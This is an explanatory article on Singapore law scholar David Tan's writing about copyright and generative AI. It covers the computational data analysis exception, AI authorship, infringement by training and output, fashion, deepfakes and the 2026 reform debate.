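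In a 2000 article that has little connection with the rest of his writing, Tan called for a new international regime to protect outer space as "the province of all mankind", a phrase from the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. The article was republished in an international law reader in 2009.

NUS Law says that Singapore's Court of Appeal and High Court have cited Tan's articles "on a number of occasions". It doesn't name the judgments, so its statement doesn't show which of his ideas the judges used or whether they agreed with him.

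## How his work came to address generative AI

Tan came to AI through his work on fair use. In November 2021, a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, *Copying Right in Copyright Law* (Tan and Lee, 2021) examined data mining, the use of computers to find patterns in large collections of material. Tan and Lee noted that the industry was worth billions and could bring immense public benefit, but had also led to lawsuits over Google Books and Google Images.

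The article covers fair use, the Personal Data Protection Act and a new exception for computational data analysis in Singapore's Copyright Act 2021, which came into force that month. A developer who copies photographs of strangers from the internet may have to comply with both copyright and data protection law, so it makes sense to treat them together. Tan explained the new Act to practising lawyers in December 2021, and in 2022 he wrote a note on data analytics in financial technology.

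### What the exception allows

The computational data analysis exception permits copying a work for analysis by computer without paying the owner or asking permission. Analysis includes using a work "as an example of a type of information or data" to improve a program. The Act's example is training a program to recognise images, according to an article on Mondaq.

The copier must have lawful access to the work, may use the copies only for analysis, and may share them only to verify the results or for joint research. The exception applies equally to businesses and universities.

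The requirement of lawful access is the most disputed. According to the Ministry of Law's *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property Regime* (2026), a developer who gets round a paywall or breaches a database's terms of use doesn't have lawful access. But the Act voids any contract term that excludes or restricts the exception. A newspaper can therefore charge for access, but it can't forbid a paying subscriber to analyse the articles by computer. It's less clear whether the Act also voids a term that allows only personal use and doesn't mention analysis. A robots.txt file, which website owners use to tell automated programs what not to copy, has no legal force.

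Some people argue that the exception doesn't cover generative AI, because Parliament passed it before the technology became widely used and because developers use the works to generate new material as well as to analyse them. The ministry disagrees and holds that the exception covers training for any kind of AI, but not what the finished model produces.

### Whether a machine can be an author

In August 2022, David Tan and Wee Liang Tan turned to the question of whether AI-generated works should have copyright in *AI, Author, Amanuensis*. They argued that AI acts as an amanuensis, an assistant who carries out somebody else's creative plan. In the exceptional case where a system creates something independently, they would deny the work copyright unless it had a link to a human being. David Tan's op-ed in the *Straits Times* that September was headlined "AI as artist: Applause, yes – but sorry,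 no copyright".

Tan (2023) sets out the legal reasons in *Generative AI and Authorship in Copyright Law*. Under Singapore's Copyright Act, copyright in a novel or a painting normally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, and the author must be a "qualified individual", such as a citizen or resident. These rules don't fit a computer program, which doesn't die or hold citizenship. Singapore's Court of Appeal has also held that a work must have a causal connection with "the engagement of the human intellect".

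At the time, OpenAI's terms of use assigned the company's rights in any output to the user. Tan pointed out that the company could assign only rights that existed, and there is no copyright in output without a human author.

His example is a prompt for a painting of the Merlion, Singapore's half-lion, half-fish emblem, in the style of Picasso. He thinks this prompt is too general to make the user an author, so the picture would be an "authorless work", however beautiful or useful. More specific prompts might be enough, but he concedes that it is unclear how specific they must be.

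An amanuensis, or human assistant, isn't the author of a work, because someone else supplied the creative plan. The Merlion example doesn't fit this idea well. The person who typed the prompt supplied hardly any plan, yet the system still produced a composition and colours. Tan leaves open whether the programmer could sometimes be the author.

His reading of British law is also doubtful. The UK protects computer-generated works and defines them as works with no human author. Tan nevertheless argues that English courts look for a human link, and cites a 2006 case in which the judge named a programmer as the author of images in a computer game. If a human author were always necessary, the British provision would cover almost nothing. The UK government has since proposed abolishing it.

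Joshua Yuvaraj, a law researcher in New Zealand, draws on psychology and neuroscience to argue that AI is more than a tool but not fully creative. He would give AI-assisted works a different level of protection from works made solely by people, according to the University of Auckland's *Can AI be truly creative and what does this mean for copyright?* (2026). This would avoid an all-or-nothing decision about the Merlion picture, but lawmakers would have to decide how much protection it deserved.

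Ben Chester Cheong worries more about favouring human effort. In *The risk of overprotecting human content creators* (The Straits Times, 2026), he imagines two designers who make essentially the same advertising image. One works on it for four hours, while the other generates several concepts with AI and spends an hour selecting and reworking one. Cheong warns that overprotecting human-made works could deprive society of some of AI's benefits. The second designer might still qualify under Tan's test because of the reworking.

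### A news article in the training data

In 2023, Tan published a two-part study of copyright infringement in the journal *SAL Practitioner*. The first part covered the copying of works to train AI and the material that AI produces, and the second covered fair use and the computational data analysis exception. According to NUS Law's *SLATE V* (2023), he presented the study that November to about fifty people, many of them senior lawyers, and asked whether existing copyright doctrines were adequate. Tan also lists two shorter articles from that year on AI training, including "The Best Things in Life are Not for Free".

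His division between training and output is useful when a chatbot's answer closely resembles material it was trained on. For example, a developer in Singapore might copy a newspaper's articles to train a chatbot. A user might later ask the chatbot for a report on a flood and receive four paragraphs that closely resemble one of the articles.

Copying the articles for training infringes copyright unless an exception applies. According to *Reform of Copyright Infringement in Light of Generative AI* (Singapore Academy of Law, 2026), training would appear to count as computational data analysis, though no Singapore court has considered the point. If the articles were free to read online, the developer is probably safe. If the developer got round a paywall, it loses the exception for computational data analysis and would have to argue fair use, which requires evidence about the effect on the newspaper's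 market.

The four paragraphs raise a separate claim, and the exception can't excuse them. The newspaper would have to show that they reproduce a substantial part of the article's wording, since nobody owns the facts about the flood. A court can infer copying if the two texts are substantially similar and the alleged copier had access to the original, as the developer plainly did here.

Who is liable may depend on the prompt. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models reproduced large parts of song lyrics in response to "very simple" prompts, such as asking for the lyrics of a named song. A plain request for news about the flood would likewise suggest that the developer is liable. The Academy expects the user to be liable if they got the text only through long and elaborate prompting. A developer can also be liable for authorising a user's infringement, and a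 court would consider how much control the developer had and what it did to prevent copying.

The newspaper might also claim that the model itself is an illegal copy. The Munich court accepted this argument for the lyrics. The English High Court rejected a related claim by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, finding that Stability's image model stored none of Getty's pictures. Getty hadn't alleged that the model contained copies, so the rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Academy thinks the answer depends on the facts about each model.

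On Tan's view of authorship, the chatbot can't be the author of the flood report, and a user who typed one general request has done too little to count as one. Nobody would own the copyright in any new sentences, so a rival website could reprint them, but not the sentences taken from the newspaper, which keeps its copyright in those.

### Two keynotes and a case for reform

In November 2024 Tan gave a keynote in Hong Kong called "AI Authorship: The East Leading the West?" He discussed *Li v Liu*, in which the Beijing Internet Court recognised a human as the author of an AI-generated work. He contrasted it with the US Copyright Office's refusals to register works made with Midjourney and similar image generators. TRAIL reports the comparison but not how he answered the question in his title.

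His 2023 paper is closer in principle to the Beijing ruling than to the US office's position. The US office doesn't accept prompting alone as a sufficient human contribution, whereas Tan thought it could be, depending on how much the user put into the prompts. Singapore's government takes a similar view and lists the detail and number of prompts among the relevant factors.

The Hong Kong scholar He Tianxiang takes a stricter view, which Tan (2026) summarises in *Introduction*, the opening piece of a journal issue on intellectual property and technology. He Tianxiang argues that people who write prompts have too little control over the result, and that copyright would give them a windfall. He also fears that protecting AI output too widely would reduce artistic diversity.

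Tan gave another keynote in Hong Kong on 25 July 2025, a month after two American rulings on AI training. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, the judge found that Anthropic had made fair use of books it bought, cut up, scanned and used for training. The judge did not excuse its use of millions of pirated books, and the company later paid US$1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. *Can copyrighted works be used to train AI?* (Chee, 2026) describes the case. In *Kadrey v Meta*, the court found that Meta's training on books by 13 authors was fair use. Experts for both sides could not make Meta's models reproduce more than 50 tokens, or short pieces of text, from the authors' books.

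Anthropic destroyed the books it scanned. A developer in Singapore wouldn't need to do so as long as it had obtained the books legally, according to the experts consulted for *No need to destroy books in Singapore to legally use them* (Chee, 2026).

Tan used *The Wizard of Oz* to describe the future, with human authors as Dorothy and AI, lawyers and collective management organisations, which license works on behalf of many creators, as her companions. Collective management organisations may struggle in Singapore, because developers that can lawfully copy works without a licence have less reason to buy one, unless they want to get past a paywall or obtain material in a more convenient form. The government calls licensing a complement to the exception that allows this copying.

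Tan made his longest argument for change in December 2025, in *Copyright in the generative AI era* (Peng and Tan, 2025), written with Peng Huijuan. They compared the United States, China and Singapore, and identified a lack of clear criteria for authorship and a risk of infringement in both training and output. They expect creativity and fairness to drive the law's development, and they want reforms that protect human creativity and encourage innovation while keeping the law predictable.

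The Singapore Academy of Law reached a different conclusion on infringement three months later. It recommended no reform because it saw no sign that the law was deficient and thought courts could settle the remaining questions on the facts. The Academy has a point about questions such as whether a particular model stores copies. But Singapore's High Court had not yet received a claim of this kind, so creators and developers may wait years for guidance.

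Daryl Lim, a legal scholar who contributed to TRAIL's journal issue, thinks fairness requires more than adjusting copyright. TRAIL summarises a 2025 article in which Lim compares the AI industry to colonial powers that took what others had made. Lim calls for transparency, and for creators to get credit and a say in how companies design the systems.

### Why fashion may benefit

Tan is more optimistic about fashion. In the *Business Times* in September 2025, he argued that designers may profit from working in a negative space, where they have little legal protection. He thinks social media and generative AI both enlarge this space, and some designers think they benefit from weak copyright protection.

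He had explained why at TRAIL's conference the month before. Singapore strongly protects logos, inventions and product designs, but copyright in fashion is weaker, so knockoffs can copy the look of a garment without copying its logo or breaking the law. AI lets more people rework existing designs, so success depends less on exclusive rights and more on setting trends, building a brand and keeping customers loyal. He also expects AI to help small businesses design clothes, furniture and packaging faster and get them to market sooner.

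The argument is strongest for newcomers. A young designer with little money can use generative AI to try more ideas, but her competitors can use it to copy her best one. An established label can rely on its brand, which trade mark law protects. Some of the success Tan describes therefore depends on strong intellectual property rights.

In the fashion book that Tan co-edited, Jyh-An Lee and Jingwen Liu give a less positive account of copying. They write that knockoffs remain a significant concern for international brands in China. Chinese courts have begun to give fashion designs more protection, through unfair competition law and trade marks for patterns, shapes and colours. Lee and Liu connect this with the Chinese economy's shift from imitation to innovation. If they are right, an industry may want stronger rights once it has more of its own designs to protect.

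### Deepfakes and cloned voices

A deepfake is media made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Copyright gives that person little protection. If a drinks company made a deepfake of an Olympic swimmer praising its product, the copyright in the original footage would probably belong to whoever filmed her.

In March 2025 Tan spoke to lawyers in Singapore about whether the country needed more legislation to regulate AI output. He reviewed the Copyright Act and two other statutes. The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act lets ministers order corrections to false statements online, and the Protection from Harassment Act lets victims of harassment and falsehoods seek court orders. He concluded that copyright law would have to work with other criminal and civil penalties to control AI. It's unclear from TRAIL's summary whether he thought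 the existing penalties were enough.

Tan's introduction to the journal issue, published in March 2026, presents other scholars' conclusions about deepfakes and voice cloning rather than his own. The issue is the first of two with papers from the August 2025 conference. Lim uses a deepfake of Taylor Swift to show how one video can involve privacy, publicity, copyright and free speech. Lim sees the patchwork of American laws as a strength because it leaves room to experiment, but would add a narrow federal right over the use of data that closely reproduces someone's identity.

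Jyh-An Lee and Xuan Sun write about cloned voices, prompted partly by the resemblance between a ChatGPT voice and Scarlett Johansson's. They compare the right of publicity, personality rights and data protection law, and find that data protection law has distinct advantages. It can give people control over recordings of their voices even when listeners wouldn't recognise the clone.

Lee and Sun's study challenges Tan's earlier work. In 2017 he doubted that Singapore's data protection law would do much for celebrities whose images advertisers had used. Tan calls the study "comprehensive" but doesn't discuss whether it changes his view. The two positions are partly compatible, because Tan was writing about lost endorsement income, while Lee and Sun are more concerned with control over the data.

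### The reform debate of 2026

Singapore's debate in 2026 has covered most of the subjects Tan had been writing about since 2021. *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception* (Singapore Academy of Law, January 2026) questioned whether a developer that breaks a contract lacks lawful access, because a breach of contract is a private wrong and not a crime. The Ministry of Law replied that this reading would substantially weaken the safeguard. Some of the people the ministry consulted want Parliament to clarify in the Act that access in breach of contract is not lawful.

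The ministry and IPOS opened a public consultation on AI, copyright and patents on 26 August. They later extended the deadline from 22 October to 5 November, according to the Ministry of Law's web page. The government asked whether the Act needed clearer wording or examples, who should be liable for infringing output, and how people could show that they had contributed enough to an AI-assisted work. It did not propose abandoning the exception. Edwin Tong, the law minister, said that large-scale use of creative works without a framework that takes account of their creation would not be good in the long term.

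Tan took part in discussions on copyright infringement before the consultation. The Singapore Academy of Law thanks him for them in its March report, where it notes that taking part does not mean endorsing its recommendations. The acknowledgements in its January report do not name him, though some contributors to both reports chose to remain anonymous. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a submission or comment by Tan on the government's consultation.
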